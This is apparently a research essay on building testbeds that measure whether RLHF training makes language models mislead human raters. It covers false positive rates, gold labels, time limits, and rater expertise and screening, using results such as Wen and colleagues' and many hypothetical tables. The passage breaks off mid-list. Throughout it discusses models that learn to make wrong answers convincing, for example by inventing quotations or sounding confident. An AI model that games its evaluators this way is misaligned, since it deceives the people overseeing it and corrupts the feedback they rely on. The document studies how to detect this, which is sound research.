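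This objection is weak if the study is blinded and every rater sees outputs from both arms in random order. Raters can then be more lenient toward one model only if something in its outputs prompts them to. The formulas also give the same result whether raters lowered their threshold or all the outputs looked more correct by the same amount, here 0.47 standard deviations. A model that had learned to sound confident about everything would produce this pattern. The second procedure has therefore produced the more misleading model by the standard of a deception testbed.

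A better objection is that clearer writing could have the same effect. The second procedure also raised the approval of correct outputs by 10 percentage points, and people benefit from accepting correct answers. Whether they gain overall depends on how often the model is wrong. If it is wrong 20% of the time, then out of 100 outputs raters accept 8 more correct ones and 4 more wrong ones. If it is wrong half of the time, they accept 5 more correct ones and 10 more wrong ones. The two effects balance at an error rate of one third, assuming that accepting a wrong answer does as much harm as rejecting a correct one. In medicine or security, accepting a wrong answer usually does much more harm.

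It is therefore reasonable to call such a model more misleading, but not to claim that it has learned to disguise its errors in particular, because that claim requires a fall in sensitivity.

The results of Wen and colleagues point to such a fall. Correctness hardly changed, so we can treat it as constant. The rise in the approved-error rate is then half the sum of the rises in approval and in the raters' error rate. This gives about 11 points for question answering with the task-specific reward, 8 with the general reward and 14 for programming. The share of outputs that were both correct and approved changed by about −5, +1 and 0 points in the same three cases. Nearly all the additional approvals therefore went to wrong outputs, which a general increase in leniency would not explain.

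### Questions that both models got wrong

The false positive rate may be higher because the model has stopped making the errors that were easy to spot, rather than because it argues more persuasively for wrong answers.

For example, suppose procedure A gets 500 of 1,000 questions wrong, and that 250 of those 500 are difficult and 250 are easy. Raters accept 60% of its wrong answers to the difficult questions and 20% of those to the easy ones, so its overall false positive rate is 40%. Procedure B gives the same wrong answers to the difficult questions but gets all the easy ones right. Its false positive rate is 60%, although no individual answer has become more convincing.

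Wen and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing the models only on questions that both got wrong. In the example, this gives 60% for both A and B, correctly showing no change in persuasiveness. The comparison is less exact for programming than for questions with two options, because one model's faulty program may fail on a rare input while the other's fails on most inputs.

This restriction has two drawbacks, however. First, questions that both models get wrong tend to be hard, and raters may find them hard too, so the false positive rate on these questions may be higher than the rate on all of a model's errors. Second, the restriction excludes errors that only one model makes, and these can matter. Suppose that procedure C gives the same wrong answers as B and also gets 100 questions wrong that A answered correctly, and that raters accept 90 of these new errors. On the questions that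 both A and C got wrong, the false positive rate is still 60% for each, so the restricted comparison shows no difference. But C misleads people more often, as its overall false positive rate is 69% and its approved-error rate is 24%, compared with 60% and 20% for A.

Wen and colleagues' sample included 50 questions that only one of the two models had answered correctly. The models were about equally accurate, so each probably got about 25 of these wrong. A false positive rate based on 25 outputs has a standard error of about 10 percentage points, which is too large to show whether the new errors were unusually convincing.

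Questions that both models got wrong are not always difficult. ICLR Blogposts reported that the starting model for question answering strongly tended to choose option B. If the trained model also favoured B, the questions that both got wrong would mostly be those whose correct answer was A. The sample would then be less biased towards hard questions, but the errors would come from favouring B instead of from a misunderstanding.

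The restricted rate is the better evidence about persuasiveness, but it should appear beside the false positive rate on all errors and the approved-error rate. If the restricted rate stays the same while the other two change, training has changed which errors the model makes. If the restricted rate rises while the approved-error rate falls, the model's errors have become more convincing but less common.

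### How many of the outputs should be wrong

Researchers can show raters equal numbers of correct and wrong outputs, or keep the model's natural proportion. The main argument for equal numbers is precision. With 200 outputs, half of them wrong, a false positive rate near 50% has a standard error of 5 percentage points. If the model is wrong only 10% of the time, a natural sample of 200 contains about 20 errors, and the standard error is 11 points. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) points out that equal numbers also give a study the same power to detect differences on correct and on wrong outputs.

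Palod and colleagues add that when a model is nearly perfect, people who carelessly accept everything it says appear to have good judgement. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) similarly criticises measuring only a judge's accuracy, because a judge who always agrees with an adviser that is right 95% of the time will also be right 95% of the time. The benchmark instead measures the difference between the reward an adviser earns by arguing for the true answer and the reward it earns by arguing for the false one. This difference is zero if the judge believes whatever the adviser argues.

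The argument for keeping the natural proportion of right and wrong answers is that it preserves the trust people have in a system that is usually right. Recchia and colleagues told participants that the model was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and 75% of its answers were right. In one of their experiments, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions on law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban, with about 20 minutes of online research per question. After the research they were more confident in the model's answer than before, even when it was wrong. A testbed should detect this kind of misplaced trust. Raters who expected half the answers to be wrong might not have shown it, but there was no such group for comparison.

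Their other experiment shows how keeping the natural proportion of correct model answers can hide the effect of interest. Half of the 192 participants read the model's arguments for both possible answers before questioning it. This did not significantly improve their overall accuracy, but in an exploratory analysis they were more accurate than the other participants on the questions the model had got wrong. Their overall Brier scores, which measure the squared error in people's stated probabilities, were nevertheless worse, because the other participants had deferred more confidently to a model that was right three times out of four.

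The proportion of wrong outputs also affects how people judge each output. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous cells in images of white blood cells. Students who knew that only 10% of the cells were cancerous missed 51.1% of the cancerous ones, and miss rates were lower when cancerous cells were more common. Raters who rarely see wrong outputs would probably also miss a larger share of them, although evaluating an argument is quite different from classifying a cell.

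Researchers can estimate the approved-error rate, the share of all outputs that are wrong but approved, by measuring the false positive rate on equal numbers of correct and wrong outputs and multiplying it by the model's natural error rate. The even split doesn't by itself distort the estimate, because the false positive rate is calculated only from wrong outputs. But if raters are more alert when half the outputs are wrong, the estimate will be too low for a model that rarely makes mistakes.

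How often raters see errors can also bias the comparison between procedures. If each rater judges only one model at its natural error rate, those who judge the more accurate model will see fewer errors and may become less watchful. That model's false positive rate could then be higher even if its errors were no more convincing. Giving every rater a mixture of outputs from both models removes this difference. The share of errors in practice questions also matters. In a field experiment with 290 participants, Epping and colleagues kept the share of cancerous cells among the main images at 20% and changed only their share among the images that came with feedback. Raising that share from 20% to 50% reduced misses and increased false alarms on the main images.

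Studies that compare training procedures usually work better when raters see equal numbers of correct and wrong outputs, because whether the arms differ matters more than the exact size of the difference in everyday use. To estimate how often people would be misled in practice, a study also needs at least a smaller group of raters who see correct and wrong outputs in their natural proportion.

In either design, the wrong outputs should be errors the models made themselves. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) distinguishes an adviser assigned to argue for a given answer from one that chooses its own. Assigning the wrong answer half the time is an easy way to get equal numbers of right and wrong outputs, but it tests how well a model can defend an error on request, not how misleading its ordinary errors are.

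### When a gold label is good enough

Gold labels have to be more reliable than the raters' verdicts, because even a small share of wrong labels can create a false difference between arms.

Suppose that one model answers 60% of two-option questions correctly and another answers 90% correctly, and that raters accept 80% of each model's truly correct outputs and 40% of its truly wrong ones. If the answer key is wrong for 4% of the questions, correct answers to those questions count as errors. Such answers make up 6% of the weaker model's apparent errors and 27% of the stronger model's, because the stronger model makes few real errors. The measured false positive rates are then 42% for the weaker model and 51% for the stronger one, although raters accept both models' real errors equally often. Studies of more accurate models therefore need a more accurate answer key.

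Researchers have obtained reliable labels in several ways. Recchia and colleagues used questions that domain experts had written or helped to adapt, and the experts verified the answers. Three specialists in blood diseases labelled the cell images that Epping and colleagues used. *EduPanel* (2026), a study of an AI system that rates teaching videos, planted errors in the system's ratings before experts checked them. Researchers can be certain that a planted error is wrong, but planted errors cannot show how convincing a model's own errors have become after training, so they are more useful for checking whether raters are paying attention.

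The label also has to cover what raters are judging. For the reading questions that Wen and colleagues used, the label covered only the chosen option. An argument that reached the right option through an invented quotation counted as correct, so a rater who believed the quotation did not count as deceived. This is acceptable if a study makes claims only about answers, but a study of whether explanations are honest would need separate labels for the statements in each argument.

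A practical check is to have experts re-examine outputs that were labelled incorrect but that most raters accepted, since these are the most likely to be mislabelled. The experts should not know which model produced an output, and they should apply the same rule to both arms of the study. They should also check some outputs labelled correct, because otherwise the corrections could only lower the false positive rate.

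### Yes-or-no verdicts and graded confidence

A yes-or-no verdict is easy to understand and corresponds to a real decision, such as whether to use a program, but it doesn't record how confident the rater is. If a rater's confidence that a wrong answer is correct rises from 60% to 95%, the verdict is "correct" both times. A much smaller rise, from 45% to 55%, changes the verdict from "incorrect" to "correct".

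The treatment of uncertain raters can even decide which procedure looks worse. Wen and colleagues counted 50% confidence as not approving, whereas Recchia and colleagues, in their experiment with online research, counted it as half correct. Suppose that raters judge 100 wrong outputs from each of two models:

| | Accept | Unsure | Reject | False positive rate, unsure = 0 | False positive rate, unsure = ½ |
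|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 40 | 30 | 30 | 40% | 55% |
| Second model | 45 | 10 | 45 | 45% | 50% |

The second model looks more misleading under the first rule but less misleading under the other. Reporting the whole distribution of confidence shows this reversal.

Graded answers also allow researchers to measure sensitivity without choosing a cut-off. The usual measure is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen correct output gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. In *EduPanel*, the AUC was 0.77. When the researchers counted an error as caught only if the expert's agreement score was 2 or lower, the experts caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly flagged 10% of the correct ratings. The experts could tell correct ratings from wrong ones fairly well but were reluctant to object. *Represented but misread* (2026) converts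 the AUC into sensitivity with the formula d′ = √2 × z(AUC), which gives 1.04 here. Calculating d′ from the 44% and 10% rates gives 1.13, which is fairly close.

The result still depends on the scale used to analyse confidence. Recchia and colleagues used log-odds, the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p), where p is the stated probability. On this scale, a change from 95% to 99% counts about four times as much as a change from 50% to 60%, so a few raters who often state probabilities near 0% or 100% can dominate an average. Raters may also mean different things by "75% confident", and payment rules can distort what they report.

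Raters' graded confidence does not show what they would do, either. The experts in *EduPanel* gave planted errors clearly lower agreement scores, but they revised their own ratings in only 21% of those cases, compared with 17% when the system was correct. A testbed can measure both by asking raters how confident they are and then, separately, whether they would accept the output.

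## How much time raters get

All of these measures depend on how long raters have to check an output. If people with three minutes accept 60% of a model's wrong answers, people with an hour might accept far fewer. Any claim based on these measures should therefore state the time limit, along with the task and the training procedure.

A short time limit can be appropriate. Wen and colleagues point out that much of the feedback developers use to train and rank models comes from anonymous users, who may spend only about a minute on it. A study of how training affects such raters should give its own raters a similar amount of time, but its results would then be weak evidence about how training affects careful reviewers.

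### Three minutes for a passage, ten for a program

Wen and colleagues gave raters three minutes to judge an answer about a passage and ten minutes to judge a program. They took both limits from earlier studies and considered them adequate but not excessive, although three minutes was very little time for the passages.

Passages in the QuALITY dataset (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021) average 5,159 tokens, or roughly 3,900 words, and about three quarters of them are fiction. *How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019) combined 190 studies and estimated that adults silently read English fiction at an average of 260 words per minute and non-fiction at 238. At 260 words per minute, the average passage takes 15 minutes to read. In three minutes, a rater can read 780 words, a fifth of the passage, with no time left for the model's argument. One argument that Wen and colleagues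 reproduce is about 160 words long, so a rater who reads it first has time for only about 600 words of the passage.

Most adults read fiction at 200 to 320 words per minute. Even at 320, they would finish only a quarter of the passage in three minutes. Reading all of it in that time would require 1,300 words per minute, and a review that Brysbaert cites concluded that people cannot exceed 1,000 without a severe loss of understanding.

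Raters did not always need the whole passage, however. Pang and colleagues asked people who had read the full text how much of it each question required, and about three quarters of the time they answered less than a third. A rater who has not read the passage has difficulty finding the right part. Looking for the lines that the argument quotes is an unreliable shortcut, because failing to find a quotation in three minutes does not prove that the model invented it, and a genuine quotation can still mislead if another part of the story contradicts it.

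Raters used the full three minutes for both models' answers. This is weak evidence of equal effort, because the limit made the times equal. If raters had needed five minutes for one model's arguments and ten for the other's, the recorded times would still have been three minutes for both. For programs, raters spent an average of 558 of the allowed 600 seconds on the RLHF model's outputs and 540 on the starting model's. These averages suggest that many raters ran out of time here too. If those who finished early took 480 seconds on average, then 65% of raters reached the limit with the RLHF model and 50% with the starting model.

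The task-specific reward model imitated the verdicts of judges who had no time limit but could not see the whole story. Wen and colleagues' raters could see the whole story but had a time limit, and more time would have let them check the arguments against the text. The published data cannot show how much of the 24-point rise in the false positive rate would have remained with a longer limit.

### Timed and untimed answers to the same questions

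Pang and colleagues collected both timed and untimed answers when they built the dataset, but showed workers no AI arguments. In the timed task, workers read a question and its four options at their own pace. They then had 40 seconds to search the passage and, after it disappeared, five seconds to answer. Five people answered each question this way, and most of them were wrong on 49.9% of the questions in the final dataset. In the untimed task, workers read a whole passage and then answered 20 questions about it. In a separate check on 367 questions, the majority answer of three untimed readers was correct 93.5% of the time, and 89.1% of the time on the questions that most timed workers had missed.

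A majority of three is usually more accurate than one person, so these figures exaggerate the benefit of time. The bonus payments allow a rough comparison of individuals. Timed workers earned 20 cents per correct answer and averaged $1.03 per ten questions, which implies they got about 52% right. Untimed workers earned at most 50 cents per answer that agreed with the majority and averaged $8.13 per 20 questions, which implies they agreed with the majority at least 81% of the time.

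The untimed workers took 50 to 60 minutes for the 20 questions, or no more than three minutes per question. Wen and colleagues' raters had about as long, but the untimed workers could read a passage once and answer many questions about it. A testbed can save reading time in the same way by having each rater judge several outputs about one passage. The disadvantages are that each rater then covers fewer passages, and that what they learn while checking one output may help them judge the next.

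### How a limit changes the comparison

Suppose three training procedures produce models that are wrong equally often. Model A contradicts itself when it is wrong. Model B argues consistently but invents quotations. Model C sets out every step of a long argument, so checking it is slow but conclusive. The hypothetical figures below show raters' accuracy on wrong answers, which is the share of those answers they reject.

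| | 1 minute | 5 minutes | 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | 70% | 75% |
| Model B | 50% | 50% | 75% |
| Model C | 50% | 55% | 90% |

With one minute, raters can only guess, so the limit hides every difference. With five minutes, they have time to notice A's contradictions but not to look up B's quotations, and B appears 20 points worse than A. With 20 minutes, they can do both, and that difference disappears. C appears more misleading than A at five minutes but less misleading at 20.

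Each result is correct for its time limit. Anyone whose reviewers have five minutes should worry about B, but should not conclude that people cannot detect its errors. Real raters who are short of time may approve almost everything instead of guessing, which would also hide the differences.

A fixed limit also leaves raters less time to check long outputs. At 238 words per minute, a 160-word argument takes 40 seconds to read and a 400-word argument takes 101. A three-minute limit therefore leaves 140 seconds to check the shorter argument and 79 to check the longer one. If training makes a model more verbose, its false positive rate may rise only because raters have less time to check. This would also affect people in a hurry outside the study, but it is different from the model learning to argue more persuasively. Researchers can separate the two effects by starting the clock after the rater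 has read the output, much as Pang and colleagues let workers read the question first.

Researchers need a rule for raters who run out of time. If an unfinished judgement counts as "not approved", a model whose outputs take longer to check will appear less misleading. Requiring a verdict in the last few seconds avoids this problem but leads to more guesses.

### Experiments on time pressure

Experiments suggest that people may rely more on AI advice when they are hurried, but the evidence is weak. In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), participants estimated the percentage of tumour cells in pathology samples with help from an AI system. On a scale from 0 (complete disagreement with the AI) to 1 (complete agreement), their average reliance was 0.49 without time pressure and 0.55 with it. Their confidence hardly changed, at 3.65 and 3.63 out of 5. If this pattern is typical, researchers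 can't use raters' stated confidence to detect that they are relying more on the model. But the reliance measure counts following good advice as well as bad, so greater reliance does not necessarily mean more errors.

*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) measured overreliance, which means following the AI when it is wrong. When people saw the AI's advice before deciding for themselves, time pressure did not significantly increase overreliance (*p* = 0.13), though a smaller effect is still possible. The experiment also found signs that people behave differently after experiencing time pressure. A rater who starts with a one-minute limit might keep rushing when given ten minutes, so it is safer to give each rater the same limit throughout.

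### When raters had twenty minutes

Giving raters more time does not always correct their mistakes. Participants in Recchia and colleagues' first experiment spent about seven minutes on each question, which the researchers thought might have been too little. Their second experiment, with 106 freelancers and 48 two-option questions, allowed much more time for checking.

The freelancers, all based in the United Kingdom, had already completed a short version of the task, and they worked on the questions over several weeks. For each question, they:

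1. stated how likely each option was to be correct;
2. read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and stated the probabilities again;
3. researched the question online for about 20 minutes, recording their screens and using no generative AI;
4. stated their final probabilities.

A randomly chosen half also received research guidance written by GPT-4. For example, one question asked which of two Lojban translations of "I could do nothing but cry" was better. The translations differed in one word, and the guidance suggested looking up both words.

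| | With guidance | Without guidance | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| All participants (106) | 73% correct | 74% correct | 0.19 |
| First wave (67) | 72% | 74% | 0.027 |
| Second wave (39) | 75% | 74% | 0.54 |

The guidance did not improve accuracy and appears to have reduced it slightly in the first wave. Experts thought only about 40% of the suggested research questions were likely to help a non-expert, so participants may have spent much of their time on unhelpful ones. In the second wave, the researchers added a bonus for correct answers and told participants they could take longer than 20 minutes, but few did. The two waves differed in several ways, so comparing them cannot show which change mattered.

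The effect of the research itself is more relevant to time limits. On average, the odds that participants gave to the correct answer roughly doubled between reading GPT-4's answer and finishing their research. Simply trusting GPT-4 more would also have raised this average, because GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions. Participants' confidence in GPT-4's wrong answers also rose, though by less than in its right ones. Their final accuracy was about what they would have achieved by always agreeing with GPT-4.

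Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports what you already believe. Participants may have treated support for any part of GPT-4's answer as support for its conclusion. Ten other people, who researched the questions without seeing GPT-4's answers, also averaged 73%. The best two scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 main participants, but two others scored 50% and 58%. Reading GPT-4's answer first may have cancelled some of the benefit of the research. But with only ten people, the true average could plausibly be anywhere from 64% to 82%, and the researchers did not assign people to this group at random.

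No group had a shorter limit, so the experiment cannot show whether raters do better with 20 minutes than with three. It did show that 20 minutes of research can leave people more confident in a wrong answer, so raters cannot replace gold labels even when they have a generous time limit. Recchia and colleagues call for studies that test whether more time helps or harms when a judge starts with the wrong belief.

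Long checks also use a lot of rater time. At 20 minutes per question, the 106 participants' research adds up to about 1,700 hours, compared with about 150 hours of human judgement in Wen and colleagues' whole study. In 100 hours, raters can give 2,000 three-minute verdicts or 300 twenty-minute ones. If each of two arms gets half of the verdicts and half of the outputs are wrong, the difference in false positive rates has a standard error of about 3 percentage points with the short limit and 8 with the long one.

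### Minimum times and reading speed

Some raters click through without reading, so many studies need a minimum time as well. In their first experiment, Recchia and colleagues excluded participants who averaged less than two minutes per question, a rule they had set in advance. Researchers can also lock the answer button for a short time, which stops raters from rushing but does not make them pay attention.

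Reading speed is a more principled basis for a cut-off. People usually read non-fiction at 175 to 300 words per minute, but a cut-off at 300 would exclude honest fast readers. Brysbaert reports an older estimate of 650 words per minute for scanning, which means searching for particular words without reading the text. At that speed, a 160-word argument takes about 15 seconds, and a rater who regularly answers sooner has almost certainly not read it. These speeds apply to prose, so programs need their own cut-off, based on a pilot study.

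The same figures help set the upper limit. Brysbaert found that the commonly quoted speed of 300 words per minute is too high, so a limit based on it gives the average reader too little time. Older adults and people who read English as a second language read more slowly than average, so a study with a tight limit may partly measure their reading speed instead of their judgement.

It matters whether researchers exclude raters or individual verdicts. A persuasive wrong answer may lead people to accept it quickly, so excluding fast verdicts can remove the very effect that the study is looking for. Suppose that raters judge 100 wrong outputs in each arm, and the researchers discard every verdict given in under 15 seconds:

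| | First arm | Second arm |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted in under 15 seconds | 10 | 35 |
| Accepted later | 30 | 25 |
| Rejected in under 15 seconds | 5 | 5 |
| Rejected later | 55 | 35 |
| False positive rate, all verdicts | 40% | 60% |
| False positive rate, fast verdicts discarded | 35% | 42% |

The exclusion shrinks the difference from 20 points to 6. If every rater sees outputs from both models, judging raters by their average speed across both arms largely avoids this problem. Recchia and colleagues similarly used each rater's average speed across questions. Reporting the results with and without the exclusions shows how much they matter.

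### One limit or several

Using a single time limit gives the most precise answer for a given budget. Suppose a study can afford 400 verdicts on wrong outputs, 200 per arm, and both arms have false positive rates near 50%. With one limit, the difference between the arms has a standard error of 5 percentage points. If the researchers randomly assign half of the raters to a short limit and half to a long one, the standard error rises to 7 points at each limit. The standard error for how much the difference changes between limits is 10 points, so the change would have to be about 20 points to be statistically significant. These figures are somewhat optimistic because they treat every verdict as independent.

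One time limit is enough for a claim about a particular group, such as annotators who spend three minutes per answer. A general claim that one procedure produces a more misleading model requires at least two, because a single limit can't show whether the difference disappears or reverses when raters have more time. Two limits that are far apart, such as three and 20 minutes, are more informative than three similar ones. To choose the longer limit, researchers can run a pilot study in which raters judge outputs from both arms without a limit, then set one that would let nearly all of them finish.

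A cheaper alternative is to ask each rater for a provisional verdict after three minutes and a final one after 20, much as Recchia and colleagues recorded probabilities before and after research. Comparing each rater's two verdicts removes much of the variation between people. But raters who know they have 20 minutes may use the first three differently from raters who have only three, and they may be reluctant to abandon a verdict they have already given. Provisional verdicts help show how judgements change during checking, but randomly assigned time limits give better evidence of what raters would do with less time.

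## Who the raters are and what they are told

The ten people who researched Recchia and colleagues' questions without AI advice varied widely in accuracy. It is tempting to put such differences down to expertise, but that word covers four things that affect a deception testbed in different ways:

- Subject knowledge means knowing the answer, or enough to work it out, without the model's help.
- Skill at checking means being able to find faults in an argument or a program on any subject.
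- Familiarity with AI errors means knowing what models tend to get wrong, such as inventing quotations.
- Prior belief is an opinion about the question, right or wrong, that the rater holds before reading the output.

When models A and B from the example on time limits are wrong, A contradicts itself and B argues consistently from invented quotations. The hypothetical figures below show the share of wrong answers that different raters accept.

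| Raters | Model A | Model B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No relevant expertise | 40% | 60% | 20 points |
| Already know half of the answers | 20% | 30% | 10 points |
| Good at spotting contradictions | 20% | 60% | 40 points |
| Know that models invent quotations | 40% | 30% | −10 points |
| Already believe the wrong answer | 80% | 85% | 5 points |

Knowledge, checking skill and familiarity with AI errors all make these raters harder to fool, but knowledge halves the difference between the models, checking skill doubles it, and familiarity reverses it. A rater who knows the answer rejects a wrong one however well the model argues for it, so knowledge reduces the rates at which the two models fool raters by the same proportion. Checking skill and familiarity each help only against a particular kind of error.

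In Wen and colleagues' programming task, the raters' skill at checking may well have widened the difference between the starting model and the RLHF model. Raters often began by looking for code that would fail in unusual cases, such as a line that reads past the end of a list. In the published examples, this quick check exposed the starting model's errors, but the RLHF model was less likely to write such lines. Raters who did not know to check for this would probably have accepted more of the starting model's faulty programs, and RLHF would have appeared to do less harm.

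Expertise is hard to measure with general tests. Recchia and colleagues gave the 192 participants in their first experiment four tests of reasoning. Accuracy on the main task correlated weakly with numeracy (0.25) and with judging logical arguments (0.15), and not significantly with the other two. But each participant answered only four main questions, so luck greatly affected their accuracy and may have hidden a stronger relationship.

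In the second experiment, which had 48 questions, experience in medicine, law or constructed languages made no significant difference. But the analysis pooled all the questions, so those on law and Lojban would have diluted a nurse's advantage on surgery. A short trial of the task itself, scored separately for each topic, would be more informative.

### Knowledge that the model lacks

Raters' subject knowledge can make a method of supervising AI look better than it is. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues reported that people who could question a language model answered test questions more accurately than people or the model alone. The test questions came from QuALITY and from MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions that test factual knowledge. Bowman and colleagues suggested that cross-examining the model had helped.

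Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations and found a pattern that does not fit this explanation well. In the MMLU data, people who ended with the right answer had sent the model 4.5 messages on average, compared with 5.6 for those who ended with a wrong one. In a replication, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. Each additional message was associated with 7% lower odds of a correct answer in the original data and 15% lower odds in the replication.

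They propose that many participants answered when they knew the answer and deferred to the model when they did not. Suppose that a model answers 60 of 100 four-option questions correctly and that a person knows the answers to 30. If their knowledge is unrelated, the model is right on 42 of the other 70, so the pair scores 72. The person alone, guessing on those 70, would score about 48. The pair beats both, although nobody has examined an argument. This strategy helps less as models improve. With a model that answers 90 questions correctly, the pair scores 93, a gain of three points over the model alone instead of twelve.

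The reanalysis is only correlational. People probably ask more when a question is hard, which would make long conversations less accurate even if every message helped. The pairs had also beaten the model on QuALITY, where the number of messages was unrelated to accuracy, so factual knowledge probably explains only part of the original success.

Recchia and colleagues' first experiment gives some further support. They chose specialist questions that participants were unlikely to be able to answer. Participants initially answered 55% correctly, barely better than guessing between two options. After questioning the model, they reached 71%, below the model's own 75%. The questions, participants and model all differed from those in 2022, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of knowledge.

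For a testbed, the simplest precaution is to ask raters for their own answer before they see the output. Researchers can then report the false positive rate separately for questions that raters could already answer. But raters who have committed to an answer may be slower to change their minds.

### Raters with opposing beliefs

Raters' prior beliefs are easiest to study on subjects that divide people. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) used 121 factual claims about COVID-19. The researchers chose 68 judges from 650 people surveyed through Prolific. Half held mainstream beliefs, and half were sceptics who thought that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks were ineffective.

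Judges gave a verdict on each claim before and after three rounds of consultancy or debate with GPT-4o. In consultancy, a single adviser argued for an assigned position, which was right about half the time. Judges could ask questions but could not consult the sources.

| Judges | Format | Sessions | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | Consultancy | 227 | 63.4% | 55.9% |
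| Mainstream | Debate | 232 | 64.2% | 71.1% |
| Sceptical | Consultancy | 221 | 59.3% | 64.3% |
| Sceptical | Debate | 216 | 62.0% | 69.0% |

Overall, judges were right 70.1% of the time after a debate and 60.0% after consultancy. The advantage of debate was 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for sceptics, but the difference between the groups was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.13).

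Some of debate's advantage over consultancy may come from practice and better judges. All the consultancy sessions came first, and only 51 of the 68 judges, chosen for thoughtful engagement and well-argued reasons, went on to the debates. Screening raters between the arms of a testbed can create an apparent difference between training procedures in the same way.

Consultancy is closer to a testbed, because the judge hears only one side. Combining the published results for right and wrong advisers gives a false positive rate for each group. When the adviser was wrong, mainstream judges ended up agreeing with it in 71% of sessions and sceptics in 53%. When it was right, they agreed in 86% and 82%. With the same AI, the two groups' false positive rates differ by 18 points, about as much as RLHF changed the rate for programs in Wen and colleagues' study. Each judge contributed several sessions,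 so this estimate is less certain than the number of sessions suggests. The difference is still a good reason to have every rater judge outputs from both models, or at least to balance the groups between models.

The judges' initial opinion of the particular claim made an even larger difference. Judges who already held the adviser's wrong position kept it in 81% of sessions, while those who started with the right answer switched to the wrong one in 51%. If most raters already believe a wrong answer, a more persuasive model can't get many more of them to accept it.

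A rater's general outlook does not predict these specific beliefs well. The two groups started with similar accuracy, and a person who trusts masks may reject the true claim that homemade cloth masks block fewer particles than surgical ones. Researchers who want to account for prior belief should therefore measure it for each question.

### Screening out credulous raters

For question answering, Wen and colleagues hired 45 native English speakers through the freelancing site Upwork, including teachers, writers, editors and students. Each judged ten arguments as practice, and the researchers examined their verdicts and written reasons. They removed people with very low accuracy, especially those who agreed blindly with the model, and kept 35.

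For programming, they hired 20 people, mainly students of computer science or electronic engineering, and kept 10 after a similar trial. Some of those removed had cheated, for example by submitting reasons that read like ChatGPT's. Others had been careless, for example by judging a program faulty after testing it with input in the wrong format.

Removing careless raters is easy to justify because they are not doing the task, but removing raters who seem to agree blindly is more questionable. Some of them may not have read the arguments, but others may have read and believed them, and a deception testbed should count those raters.

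Screening raters can increase or decrease the measured difference between two models. Suppose 35 careful raters accept 40% of one model's wrong answers and 60% of the other's, and the researchers could keep or remove ten credulous raters.

| | First model | Second model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 careful raters only | 40% | 60% | 20 points |
| All 45, if the ten accept everything | 53% | 69% | 16 points |
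| All 45, if the ten accept 50% and 95% | 42% | 68% | 26 points |

If the ten raters accept everything, they only add noise, and removing them makes the difference easier to detect. If they are persuaded by fluent arguments but not by clumsy ones, removing them hides part of the effect. Wen and colleagues do not report how the raters they removed judged each model, so readers can't tell which case is closer to theirs.

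Screening almost certainly lowered the false positive rates. The raters had already shown some resistance to a model's arguments, whereas developers often train on feedback from anonymous users who have passed no such test. The results are therefore good evidence that RLHF can mislead fairly careful people, but they probably understate how often it would mislead unscreened people.

Ten practice items are also too few to judge accuracy reliably. A rater with a long-run accuracy of 60% will get four or fewer right in about 17% of ten-item sets, and one who only guesses will get at least six right in 38%. Reading the raters' written reasons, as Wen and colleagues did, helps correct for this but makes the decision more subjective.

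A fairer screen would use material that neither model wrote, such as an argument that plainly defends the other option or an answer to a different question. A rater who accepts these has probably not read them. A rater who rejects them should stay in the study, even if that rater believes the models' arguments. Practice items with feedback also shouldn't all come from one model, because raters would learn to recognize that model's errors and not the other's.

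### Telling raters how often the model is right

Recchia and colleagues told all their participants that the model was usually right. In the first experiment, they asked a comprehension question about this statement and replaced anyone who got more than three comprehension questions wrong. The effect of the statement is unknown because everyone received it.

There is clear reason to expect some effect, because a rater's initial confidence can change the verdict. Suppose a rater finds a fault that is twice as common in wrong answers as in right ones. If the rater starts with odds of 3 to 1 that the answer is right, as an accuracy of 75% implies, the fault reduces them to 3 to 2, so the rater is still 60% confident and approves. A rater who starts with even odds is only 33% confident after finding the same fault, and rejects the answer.

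This can change the difference between procedures as well as the overall approval rate. Suppose one model's wrong answers usually contain two independent faults of this kind and the other's usually contain one. Raters who start out 75% confident that an answer is correct drop to 43% for the first model's wrong answers and 60% for the second's, so they reject the first model's answers and accept the second's. Raters who start at 50% reject both, so the difference in approval disappears.

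If half of the outputs in a study are wrong, telling raters that the model is usually right would be false, and attentive raters might stop believing the instructions. Leaving out the model's accuracy is honest, but each rater then has to guess how often it is right. Recchia and colleagues suggest that even highly trained judges may assume a model is competent, since someone is paying them to evaluate it.

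A true statement about the whole set of answers, such as "about half of these answers are wrong," gives all raters the same initial expectation. It should not give a separate figure for each model, because raters could then work out which model produced which outputs. To study people's trust in a usually reliable system, researchers can instead give randomly assigned groups different descriptions, as long as each description is true of the outputs that group sees.

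### Teaching raters how they may be misled

Instructions can also teach raters what to look for. Participants in Recchia and colleagues' first experiment spent a median of 18 minutes on a tutorial that recommended, for example, asking the model for specific facts and restarting the conversation to check for contradictions. Each participant had one question that the model had originally got wrong, and 72 of the 192 participants answered theirs correctly.

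In 40 of those 72 cases, participants drew out contradictions or combined what they learned from several lines of questioning. In another 20, the model supported the right answer this time. There was no group without the tutorial, so these numbers do not show that it helped. Raters also cannot cross-examine a model when they judge a fixed output, and looking for contradictions would work less well against a model that training has made more consistent.

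Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, tested a briefing in a preregistered experiment with 749 adults in the United States. From 214,646 fact-checked claims, they had identified 13 groups of persuasion strategies that are common in misinformation, such as appeals to authority and to fear. They randomly assigned each participant to one of five conditions:

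- no briefing;
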